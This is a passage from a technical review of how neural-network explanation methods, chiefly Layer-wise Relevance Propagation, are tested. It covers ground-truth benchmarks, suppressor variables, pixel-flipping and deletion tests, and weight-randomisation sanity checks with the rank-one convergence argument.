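| Gradient times input | 97.9% | −98.8% | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 99.0% | −69.0% | 25.4% |

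Two steps make up about 15% of a sequence of 13 or 14, so the two proportional rules did no better than spreading the relevance evenly. The LRP rules ranked similarly on addition, where signal-takes-all put 99.95% of the relevance on the two numbers and the proportional rule put 18% on them.

Gradient times input did about as well as signal-takes-all on both tasks. The test is therefore strong evidence against the other gate rules but no evidence that LRP improves on this simpler method. The output is a linear function of the two numbers, which suits both methods. Arras and colleagues describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method on harder problems.

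Occlusion worked for addition, with 99.8% of the relevance on the right numbers, but failed for subtraction, where three quarters of the relevance went to other steps. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion disrupted the networks because it removes one of the two relevant numbers that every training sequence contained. This doesn't fully explain the relevance on the other steps. Occluding one of those steps may also have disrupted the networks, because it leaves both slots at zero, a combination that never occurred in training.

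If so, the numbers in the second slot did affect the computation, perhaps by controlling a gate, and their correct relevance is debatable. Arras and colleagues avoided a related problem by leaving out the separate marker that shows which numbers count in the original version of the task, because it was unclear how much relevance a marker should get. But a marker could well work through a gate, as the moneybag did in the reinforcement-learning game, so the test leaves out a situation in which signal-takes-all is likely to fail.

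### Hybrid documents and verbs

In 2018, Poerner and colleagues designed two tests of explanation methods for text that need no human annotation. In the first, they shuffled sentences from different documents, joined them in groups of ten and had a trained network classify each hybrid document. They used Yelp reviews with two classes and newsgroup posts with 20. If the network chose "Middle East politics", for example, the word that the explanation method scored as most relevant should come from a post on that topic.

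The second test uses subject-verb agreement. A network reads the beginning of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. The most relevant word should be the subject, "link". This test is harder than the first because other nouns often come between the subject and the verb.

Poerner and colleagues tested several architectures. For LSTMs, the most relevant word was in the right place in the following share of cases:

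| Method | Hybrid reviews | Hybrid newsgroup posts | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Gradient times input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Occlusion of single words | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Poerner and colleagues ran LRP using the epsilon rule with a very small ε and gave the gates no relevance. LIMSSE, which they introduced in the same paper, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for random snippets of up to six words. It did best on the hybrid documents but poorly on verbs, because a snippet is often too short to contain both the subject and the words that identify it as the subject. LRP was close to the best method on all three. These results are more credible because the researchers had not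 developed LRP and were comparing it with their own method.

LRP also clearly outperformed gradient times input here, unlike in the arithmetic test. For a convolutional network on newsgroup posts, both methods scored 0.89, as expected, because they are nearly equivalent in ReLU networks. LRP's advantage over gradient times input in this study is therefore specific to networks with gates.

The assumed explanations are not always right. A positive review can contain negative sentences, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural even though it isn't the subject. Poerner and colleagues therefore trust the ranking of the methods more than the absolute scores.

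The LSTM sometimes predicted the wrong form of the verb. In 52% of these cases, the word with the highest LRP score was a noun that matched the wrong form, compared with 12% for a random word. This is better evidence of faithfulness than LRP's successes on correct predictions, because the network had presumably relied on something other than the subject, and a method that simply marked subjects would not explain the error.

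Human annotations would also be imperfect answers. In one post about electronics, LRP marked the surname "Kolstad", which a human annotator had not considered relevant. But 11 of the name's 13 appearances in the collection were in the electronics newsgroup, so the network had probably learned it as a clue to the topic.

In 2025, Arras and colleagues rebuilt the verb test for transformer language models, with 29,000 samples. They explain the difference between the scores for the singular and plural verb, so words that raise both scores equally do not count. They also report that an earlier benchmark of this kind had identified the wrong words as subjects.

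### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) introduces an image benchmark built from computer-rendered scenes. Each of its 10,000 images shows 3 to 10 simple objects on a grey surface, and the network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The rendering software records which pixels belong to the sphere. Different questions about the same image concern different objects, so a method can't do well by marking everything that stands out.

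The benchmark has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones, which can involve comparing, counting or locating several objects. The network combines convolutional layers for the image with an LSTM for the question, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the correct object. Rank accuracy takes as many of the most relevant pixels as the object has and calculates how many of them lie on it. For simple questions that the network answered correctly, the averages were:

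| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, best combination of rules | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 throughout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

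Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer.

When LRP missed the correct object, it mostly marked another object rather than the background. Its mass accuracy rose to 0.90 when the network's confidence in its answer was almost total, so part of the error may come from the network's uncertainty between objects. On complex questions, 0.82 of the relevance lay on the objects that the question singled out.

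The best combination was the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the hidden layers and the zᴮ-rule for the pixels. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers, as the usual composites do, did not improve the results. Arras and colleagues suggest that composites help ordinary image classifiers because those networks process an image similarly for every class until the final layers. In this network, the question influences the processing earlier. Using the epsilon rule in every layer gave very poor results, although it had worked well for text. With the question held fixed, the image part behaves like a ReLU network, where this rule is almost the same as gradient times input.

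The size of LRP's lead is less certain than the table suggests. Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its scores on the benchmark itself, and a user with a new model has no such scores to go by. The settings mattered a lot for some methods. Integrated gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with a grey reference image but 0.27 with the black one its inventors had used. For mass accuracy, the best way to combine the colour channels usually involved squaring their scores. Squaring removes the signs and turns a ratio of 3 to 1 between two pixels into 9 to 1, so a few strong pixels dominate the result. Samek, one of Arras's co-authors, also helped develop LRP.

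The network might have used an object's shadow to recognise its shape, but the benchmark would count relevance on the shadow as an error. To check the assumption that the network uses the object itself, Arras and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about colour, which can only be answered from the object. The mass accuracy of LRP was 0.87, almost the same as before, so the assumption seems reasonable.

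### A chaotic system with known equations

All these tests check where the relevance is, but few check its sign or size. In August 2026, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested both on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection that weather researchers use to study chaos. Three equations determine how its state changes:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

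dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The state traces a butterfly-shaped path with two lobes. Higgs and colleagues trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, which it did almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). They calculated reference explanations from the equations, without using the network.

The first reference is the sensitivity of the true future state to small changes in the current one. The second multiplies this sensitivity by the current state, so it is gradient times input with the physical system in place of the network. Higgs and colleagues use this second reference for LRP. A third reference accumulates sensitivities along a path from an average state and is meant for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

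With the epsilon and gamma rules, LRP recovered both the direction and the relative size of the contributions in the second reference well. Excluding LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the attribution methods tested against their own references had the correct sign in 90% to 100% of cases, and the correlation of the sizes was between 0.86 and 0.99. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 did worse. Its signed scores had a correlation of 0.68 with gradient times input, compared with 0.95 for the epsilon and gamma rules. Higgs and colleagues applied the alpha-beta rule in only one layer for the heatmaps they show, and the epsilon rule in the rest, so a single layer was enough to change the explanation substantially.

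The Lorenz results reverse the ranking from CLEVR-XAI, where the alpha-beta rule did best and the epsilon rule very poorly. CLEVR-XAI measures where the evidence is and ignores its sign. In a physical forecast, however, influences that lower a value matter as much as those that raise it, and the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 discards them. The Lorenz reference also defines a contribution as gradient times input, which favours rules close to that definition. The alpha-beta rule's low score is therefore a reason not to read its results as signed physical contributions, but it doesn't prove that the rule is unfaithful in general.

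LRP did not recover the sensitivities, but it is not meant to measure them. Near the centre of the butterfly, a small change in x or y can decide which lobe the state moves to. Both variables are close to zero there, so the epsilon rule gives them little relevance.

The network's forecasts were most accurate in the stable lobes, but most methods' explanations agreed least with the physics there. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors hardly grow in these regions, so a network can forecast well without having learned the correct dynamics. The disagreement may therefore come from the network and not from LRP. Because the reference explanations come from the equations, the test can't fully separate these two causes.

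### Inputs that only cancel noise

Even when a network solves a task in the best possible way, it can be unclear which inputs deserve relevance. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. The first input is a signal plus noise, x₁ = s + d, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = d. The task is to recover s, and the perfect model is

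f(x) = x₁ − x₂ = s

If s and d are independent, x₂ on its own is useless for predicting s, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x₁. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. With the basic rule, LRP gives the following scores for the same signal and three different amounts of noise:

| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | Output | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
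| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

In the last row, the input that carries the signal appears to count against the prediction, and all the positive relevance goes to the noise. The scores add up correctly in every row.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe how an explanation could mislead a doctor. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease, but its normal level differs between men and women. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex, so sex gets relevance even if the disease is equally common in both sexes. A doctor might wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor, or that the model is biased.

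To measure the effect, Wilming and colleagues generated images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a noise pattern unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets. They counted any relevance in the right half of an image as an error, because nothing there depended on the class.

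Both LRP variants, the basic rule and the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, put substantial relevance in the upper right corner, even when the classifier was almost perfect. In the example shown, the lower left corner, which contained only signal, got much less. LRP's overall performance was moderate. The best methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, also use statistics of the training data. They are based on measuring how each input varies with the model's output. In the two-variable example, the covariance of x₂ with the output is zero, so they correctly assign the suppressor no relevance.

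However, the heatmaps from these two methods looked much the same for a single image as for the whole dataset. Wilming and colleagues infer that the heatmaps depend mainly on the training data, which is a serious drawback for explaining individual predictions.

Suppressors also occur outside artificial examples. *EXACT* (2024) points out that when noise is correlated between neighbouring pixels, a pixel next to an object can help remove noise from the object. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) mentions lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the one of interest as other examples. Nobody knows how much suppressors affect explanations in practice, and Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply elsewhere.

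### Error or correct report?

Haufe and colleagues consider relevance on a suppressor an error for most purposes. They argue that people use explanations to check models, discover scientific relationships or choose interventions, and that all of these uses require important features to be statistically associated with the target. LRP fails this standard, as do Shapley values, integrated gradients and many other methods. Deletion tests don't reveal the failure. In the first row of the table, setting x₂ to zero changes the output from 1 to 4, so the relevance assigned to x₂ would pass a deletion test.

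Other researchers want an explanation to describe the model and not the data. Arras and colleagues wrote in 2019 that methods like LRP are meant to reflect only how the model itself treats an input, without using the data distribution for averaging or noise removal. Sarpong and Commey likewise define faithfulness by what the model does. From this perspective, the scores of 4 and −3 are correct because the model did add 4 and subtract 3.

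Haufe and colleagues reply that it is unclear what "using" x₂ means when the output is statistically independent of it. If the noise itself changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same, but if only the value entered for x₂ changes, so does the output. LRP describes the effect of changing x₂ alone, while the conclusions people draw about the world usually concern changes in the noise.

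The proposed standard can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it completely, so testing each feature separately would mark both as unimportant. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not extend to non-linear tasks in which the information lies in the relationship between features.

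The two sides partly agree. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. But even a faithful list of these features doesn't show why the model uses them. The suppressor results therefore limit what we can conclude from a heatmap, but they aren't evidence that LRP misrepresents the model's computation.

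This limit matters in the search for Clever Hans predictors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, the misleading features behind many shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark that is equally common in both classes. A network may use the watermark only to subtract it from the pixels it covers. The networks in that study worked just as well on images without the watermark, and trying to correct such a network could make it worse.

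The source tag on the horse photographs was a shortcut because it was correlated with the label, and the heatmap alone could not show that correlation. An analyst who finds relevance on a watermark should therefore also count how often the watermark appears in each class.

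## Evidence from deleting inputs and randomising weights

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction made by a network trained on ordinary photographs, but researchers can still test a heatmap by changing the input or the model. In a deletion test, they remove the pixels or words with the highest relevance scores, which should quickly lower the model's score. They can also run a randomisation test, replacing the model's learned weights with random ones, which should change the heatmap.

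### Pixel-flipping

Pixel-flipping is the best-known deletion test:

1. Compute a heatmap for the prediction.
2. Sort the pixels, or small regions, from most to least relevant.
3. Replace the first one with another value and run the model again.
4. Continue down the list without restoring anything, and plot the score against the number of removals.

If the curve falls steeply at the start, the heatmap has put influential pixels first. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) summarises the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, use the area over the curve (AOPC), which is the average drop from the original score:

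AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾))

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, k runs from 0 to L, and the result is averaged over many images. Suppose three removals lower a score from 10 to 4, then 2, then 1 with one heatmap, and to 9, then 7, then 1 with another. The AOPC is 5.75 for the first and 3.25 for the second, although both end at the same score.

The deletion test uses only the order of the relevance scores. In the small network f = 2h₁ − h₂ with the input (1, 2), setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 5 to 0, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it only to 4. Five of the six rules compared on this network rank x₂ first, and the sixth gives a tie. The test cannot distinguish those five, even though the share of relevance they give x₁ ranges from zero to 41%.

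Bach and colleagues ran the first tests in 2015 on handwritten digits. Their ReLU network classified 99.2% of the digits correctly. Its inputs ranged from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could flip a pixel by changing its sign. When they flipped the pixels with the highest scores first, the prediction for the correct digit fell sharply and the network eventually classified the image as another digit. When they started with pixels whose scores were close to zero, the prediction fell much more slowly.

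Bach and colleagues used two variations to test more specific claims. In the first, they flipped only background pixels with high scores, and the threes turned into eights. The empty space to the left of a "3" was therefore evidence for the class. In the second, they explained why a "3" was not an "8" and flipped the pixels with the most negative scores. At an intermediate stage, the network classified the threes as eights. The same procedure worked less well for turning fours into nines, because it produced a noisy blob on top of a stick.

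Bach and colleagues acknowledge that testing on digits slightly favours their method, since classifiers learn digits well and probably rely on similar shapes to people. There is also no obvious way to flip a pixel in a photograph, since a grey patch, for example, would hide a flower but not a grey road.

### The comparison on photographs

Samek and colleagues adapted the test to photographs by replacing regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours. They replaced the 100 most relevant regions, or 15.7% of each image, and repeated this ten times to average out the randomness. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two scene collections, SUN397 and MIT Places. One network classified the ImageNet photographs, and another, trained on MIT Places, classified both scene collections.

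LRP had the highest AOPC on all three collections, and the epsilon rule did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1. Deconvolution, an older backward method that discards negative evidence, came second. Sensitivity came last, and on SUN397 it did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the network having been trained on other photographs, which made its gradient unreliable on SUN397.

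This was good evidence that LRP improved on the methods common in 2015, but the methods it was compared with were weak. The sensitivity heatmaps used the size of the gradient without its sign, and the comparison did not include gradient times input or integrated gradients. The researchers who ran the test had also developed LRP, but they point out that the test does not use conservation and so does not favour LRP by design.

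AOPC values are comparable only for the same model and the same images. In another experiment, the AOPC of a network's heatmaps rose with its accuracy during training. Cluttered scenes also reduced every method's advantage over a random order, because they contain evidence almost everywhere.

### Deleting words from an LSTM's input

In 2019, Arras and colleagues applied the same idea to the LSTM that classified movie reviews. They deleted up to three words from each of the 1,849 test sentences that had at least ten words. If the LSTM had classified a sentence correctly, they deleted the words with the highest relevance for the true class, which should lower accuracy. If it had misclassified the sentence, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance for the true class, which should raise accuracy.

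The table gives the change in accuracy on a scale where deleting random words scores 0 and occlusion scores 100. Occlusion is hard to match because it ranks words by how much removing each one changes the predicted probability, which is almost what the test measures.

| Method | Highest relevance first | Lowest relevance first |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal takes all | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, proportional | 15 | 11 |
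| LRP, absolute-value proportional | −1 | −1 |
| LRP, half each | −3 | 3 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |
| Occlusion, using the class score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, using the probability | 100 | 100 |

Signal-takes-all matched occlusion at finding the words that supported a correct prediction, and it needed only one backward pass. Occlusion needs a separate run for every word, as does contextual decomposition, which tracks a chosen word's contribution through the LSTM. The standard deviations in the first column reach almost 16, so the difference between 97 and 92 means little. But the gap to the other gate rules is far too large to be noise, and two of those rules did no better than deleting random words.

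The result also distinguishes signal-takes-all from gradient times input, which the addition and subtraction tasks could not do. LRP probably scored lower in the second column because it explained the score of only one class, while a probability depends on the scores of all five. Occlusion did equally poorly when it used that one score.

### The objection that deletion creates unnatural inputs

Photographs used to train a classifier do not normally contain squares of random colour, so its score may fall because the altered image is unlike the training data, even if the removed region did not matter. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) considers this one of the most serious flaws of pixel-flipping, and notes that the fall in the score combines the effects of losing information and adding isolated, artificial pixels. Sarpong and Commey list unnatural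 perturbations among the hidden choices that a paper should report so that readers can interpret its results.

Comparing each method with a random order partly answers the objection, because random removal also damages the image. But removing scattered pixels creates more artificial edges than removing a compact block of the same size, so a noisy heatmap could lower the score faster than a smooth one without identifying anything important.

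Another reply is to replace the pixels in a way that changes the image less. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues filled the gaps by inpainting, which estimates the missing pixels from their surroundings. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) also uses inpainting, to limit uncontrolled behaviour of the classifier. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) replaces patches with a blurred copy, which removes texture but preserves the colours.

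Even with inpainting, a steep initial drop in the curve can be misleading, because the method may have found pixels that can fool the network rather than the pixels on which it based its prediction. In the 2021 review, integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial drop on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but then its curve flattened. Samek and colleagues connect this with adversarial examples, in which small, specially chosen changes fool a network. They report that LRP and occlusion did not have this problem.

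A third reply is to retrain the network. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses the remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test, which removes the most relevant pixels from the training images and trains new classifiers on what remains. The new classifiers are familiar with damaged images, so a large drop in accuracy means that the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image could not replace.

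However, ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. Suppose that a network recognises horses only by a source tag. A faithful heatmap marks the tag, but a new network trained without tags can learn to recognise the horses themselves. Its accuracy may hardly drop, in which case the faithful heatmap would fail the test.

No replacement for deleted pixels is neutral, so a result is more convincing if it holds for several. LRP beat gradient heatmaps when pixels were replaced with random colours in 2015 and with blurred patches in 2022, so its advantage is unlikely to come from one way of damaging the image.

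### Leave-one-out scores in transformers

Leave-one-out, the simplest deletion test, removes one input, records the change in the output, and restores the input before removing the next. In a linear model without a bias, this change equals the relevance that the basic rule assigns to the input. In October 2025, You et al. found that the two values differ in transformers.

One experiment compared AttnLRP, which sends relevance through the attention weights, with the older method that holds these weights constant. Both were tested on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, fine-tuned on single sentences from movie reviews (SST) and on longer reviews (IMDB). As in the tests of DynamicLRP, a higher deletion score is better.

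| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: deletion score | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

You et al. blame two of AttnLRP's rules. One splits relevance equally between two multiplied factors, which makes the scores depend on the order of the multiplications. To test this, they built two small networks with the same weights and outputs but a different order of multiplication in the attention layer. Leave-one-out gave identical scores for both networks. The AttnLRP scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other and almost none with the leave-one-out scores.

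The other is the softmax rule, which can spread relevance over tokens that contribute nothing, because softmax produces attention weights even when the match scores are equal. The rule also relies on the slope of the softmax at the actual match scores. If those scores are large but similar, the slope is of little use for predicting the effect of removing a token.

Holding the attention weights constant avoids both rules and raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.52. When You and colleagues did this one layer at a time, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers, peaking around layers 6 and 10. They suggest treating a whole attention block as one unit, as programs already do with convolution and batch normalisation, but have not tested this.

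The evidence against the softmax rule is limited. On IMDB, the correlation rose only from 0.25 to 0.26. You et al. suspect that words in longer texts are more strongly related to each other, which would make removing any one word less informative. BERT was also the only full transformer they tested.

Leave-one-out is also an imperfect reference. If a review calls a film both "great" and "superb", removing either word may change nothing because the other remains, and both words then get a score of zero. This may be why leave-one-out had a much lower deletion score than either version of LRP on IMDB, where the test removes many words together. Low agreement with leave-one-out shows that LRP doesn't predict the effect of removing a single word, but LRP may still have correctly identified the words that together support the prediction.

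The deletion scores don't clearly favour either method. AttnLRP was slightly ahead on SST, and constant attention weights were ahead on IMDB.

### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap can look convincing without depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image. It uses no trained model, but its output looks strikingly similar to some published heatmaps.

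"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" proposes two kinds of test. The first replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, either progressively from the output layer downward or in one layer at a time. The second trains a new network on randomly shuffled labels, which it can only memorise. In both cases, the heatmaps should differ from those of the original network.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an image network called Inception v3 and of several smaller networks. Heatmaps from gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed. Other researchers later found a bug that had exaggerated this result for the early layers, but they confirmed that guided backpropagation fails the test.

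For gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison includes the signs of the scores. The ranking of the signed scores lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The absolute values still resembled the original, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. Multiplying an image by random numbers also preserves its outline, because dark pixels stay close to zero.

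Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP, but their results for gradient times input also apply to the epsilon rule with a very small ε. This rule passes the randomisation test if the heatmap keeps its signs, but can appear to fail if a program discards them. The results don't show whether the alpha-beta rule, which most composites use in the convolutional layers, would pass.

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested several LRP rules on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, using 200 images. With α = 1 and β = 0, the heatmaps from VGG-16 barely changed when some of its convolutional layers had random weights.

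The problem also appeared in networks with intact weights. When Sixt and colleagues explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the heatmaps barely changed. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost the same. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had already seen this effect in their own picture of a cat and a dog, and Sixt and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for it.

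### Why the upper layers can stop mattering

For a fixed input, one step of the backward pass multiplies the relevance scores by a matrix. Each column belongs to a neuron in the upper layer and lists the shares that it sends to the neurons below. With α = 1 and β = 0, no share is negative. For two neurons per layer, the matrix could be

| | From upper neuron 1 | From upper neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
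| To lower neuron 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| To lower neuron 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If all the relevance starts at upper neuron 1, the lower neurons get 0.7 and 0.3. If it starts at upper neuron 2, they get 0.4 and 0.6. Going back through another layer with the same matrix gives (0.61, 0.39) and (0.52, 0.48). These two results are closer together because each is a weighted average of the matrix's columns, and averaging reduces differences.

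The basic rule allows negative shares, such as the shares of 2 and −1 for h₂ in the small network. The next table compares the matrix above with one whose columns are (2, −1) and (−1, 2):

| Layers passed | Non-negative shares, start at neuron 1 | Non-negative shares, start at neuron 2 | Signed shares, start at neuron 1 | Signed shares, start at neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.400, 0.600 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
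| 2 | 0.610, 0.390 | 0.520, 0.480 | 5, −4 | −4, 5 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 | 14, −13 | −13, 14 |
| 6 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.571, 0.429 | 365, −364 | −364, 365 |

Relevance adds up to 1 in every case. With non-negative shares, the starting distribution of relevance hardly affects the result after six layers. The product of the six matrices has two nearly identical columns, so it is close to a matrix of rank one, in which every column is a multiple of the same column. The pixels therefore receive relevance in the ratio 4 to 3, however it was distributed above. The upper layers, which distinguish between the classes, can then change only the overall size or sign of the heatmap, and the usual normalisation removes differences in size.

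With signed shares, the difference between the two results triples at every layer. The heatmap still depends on the class, but the scores become very large and mostly cancel out. The negative shares that preserve information about the upper layers can therefore also make a heatmap noisy.

Sixt and colleagues prove that an infinite product of non-negative matrices approaches rank one if the matrices converge to a limit that has no column of zeros and no two orthogonal columns. The condition on orthogonal columns matters because neurons that share no inputs do not mix their relevance. In a convolutional layer, neurons in distant parts of the image share no inputs, so the heatmap loses information more slowly than in a fully connected layer.

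A real network has a limited number of layers, so the researchers measured how far this process goes. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with different sets of random numbers, passed each set back through the network and compared the directions of the results. A cosine similarity of 1 means that only the size or sign can differ. In the six-layer network, the median similarity for α = 1 and β = 0 exceeded 0.999999.

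The theorem and the measurements give different answers for different rules:

- The basic rule does not converge, and neither does the epsilon rule if ε is very small, because both are close to gradient times input.
- The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 converges, as do the rules of deep Taylor decomposition, because all their shares are non-negative.
- The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 has some negative shares, so the theorem does not apply, but the rule still converged in the experiments. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50. Still larger values prevent it, at the cost of noisy heatmaps.
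- Composites escape only in part. On VGG-16, the basic rule in the fully connected layers lets the class influence which areas of the heatmap are strong. The alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers then determines the finer detail almost independently of the class. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, composites did not solve the problem.

Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule. Their theorem does not apply to it because it allows negative shares, but it approaches the positive-weights rule as γ increases. Sixt and colleagues expect rules with non-negative shares to converge in recurrent networks too, since LRP treats these networks as long chains of layers. This prediction does not cover the LSTM results above, which used the epsilon rule.

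DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those for a reference input, also passed. It lets positive and negative relevance influence each other as they move back through the network. When the researchers removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which supports their explanation.

### The reply from LRP's developers

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's original developers, replied in 2022. They started from the finding that LRP and guided backpropagation ranked below gradient methods in randomisation tests, but clearly above them when they replaced image patches with blurred copies. They argued that randomisation tests are a poor way to rank methods, for two main reasons.

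The first is that the usual measure of similarity rewards noise. Randomisation tests often compare heatmaps by their structural similarity (SSIM), which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two unrelated patches of random noise have a covariance of about zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as the best possible result. A method that ignored the model and drew random heatmaps would therefore win. Gradient heatmaps are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

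The second is that a network with random upper layers still shares a lot with the original. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no change in the layers above can make the grass relevant. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose that two groups contain the same number of activations, but the activations in one are ten times as strong. With random weights, if the stronger group's contribution to the next neuron is positive, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

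Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the output of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a completely different heatmap would have been wrong. The heatmap hardly changed, and LRP showed that most of the relevance had bypassed the random layer.

Binder and colleagues still accept that explanations should change when a model's weights and behaviour change. They recommend using the test only to check whether explanations change at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

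### What remains of the charge

The reply makes a convincing case against ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomisation. It shows that a method whose heatmaps change less may be more faithful, and that a low similarity score may only reflect noise. But it does not refute the rank-one result, which concerns the propagation rules and does not depend on SSIM or random weights.

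The reply also doesn't explain why the heatmaps for different classes are nearly identical. Some similarity is reasonable, because a cat and a dog share many low-level features, but a heatmap that is the same for both classes cannot show why the network gave them different scores.

A simpler explanation for the contradiction between the tests may be that most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A heatmap that marks this object whichever class the user selects can still do well in a deletion test, because covering the object lowers the score. A heatmap that ignores the upper layers can therefore get good deletion results. Retraining doesn't separate methods that ignore the upper layers from those that don't, either. Sixt and colleagues point out that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation both did worse than a random baseline in ROAR, although only guided backpropagation ignores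 the upper layers.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps differently, as representing the input information that the network uses rather than scoring the inputs. This interpretation could explain why the heatmaps remain useful for finding spurious correlations, but it abandons LRP's central claim that each relevance score is a share of one particular output.

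The criticism therefore applies to deep Taylor decomposition and to the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in every layer of a deep network, and largely applies to α = 2 and β = 1. It does not apply to the basic rule or to the epsilon rule with a small ε, and it applies to composites mainly in the fine detail or in networks like ResNet-50. Users can check their own model by computing heatmaps for two classes on the same image, normalising them and subtracting one from the other.

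How much this matters depends on the task. Sixt and colleagues accept that heatmaps of brain scans may still be useful for Alzheimer's disease, because local low-level features are enough to predict it and a scan contains no competing objects.

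## Evidence from audits of trained models

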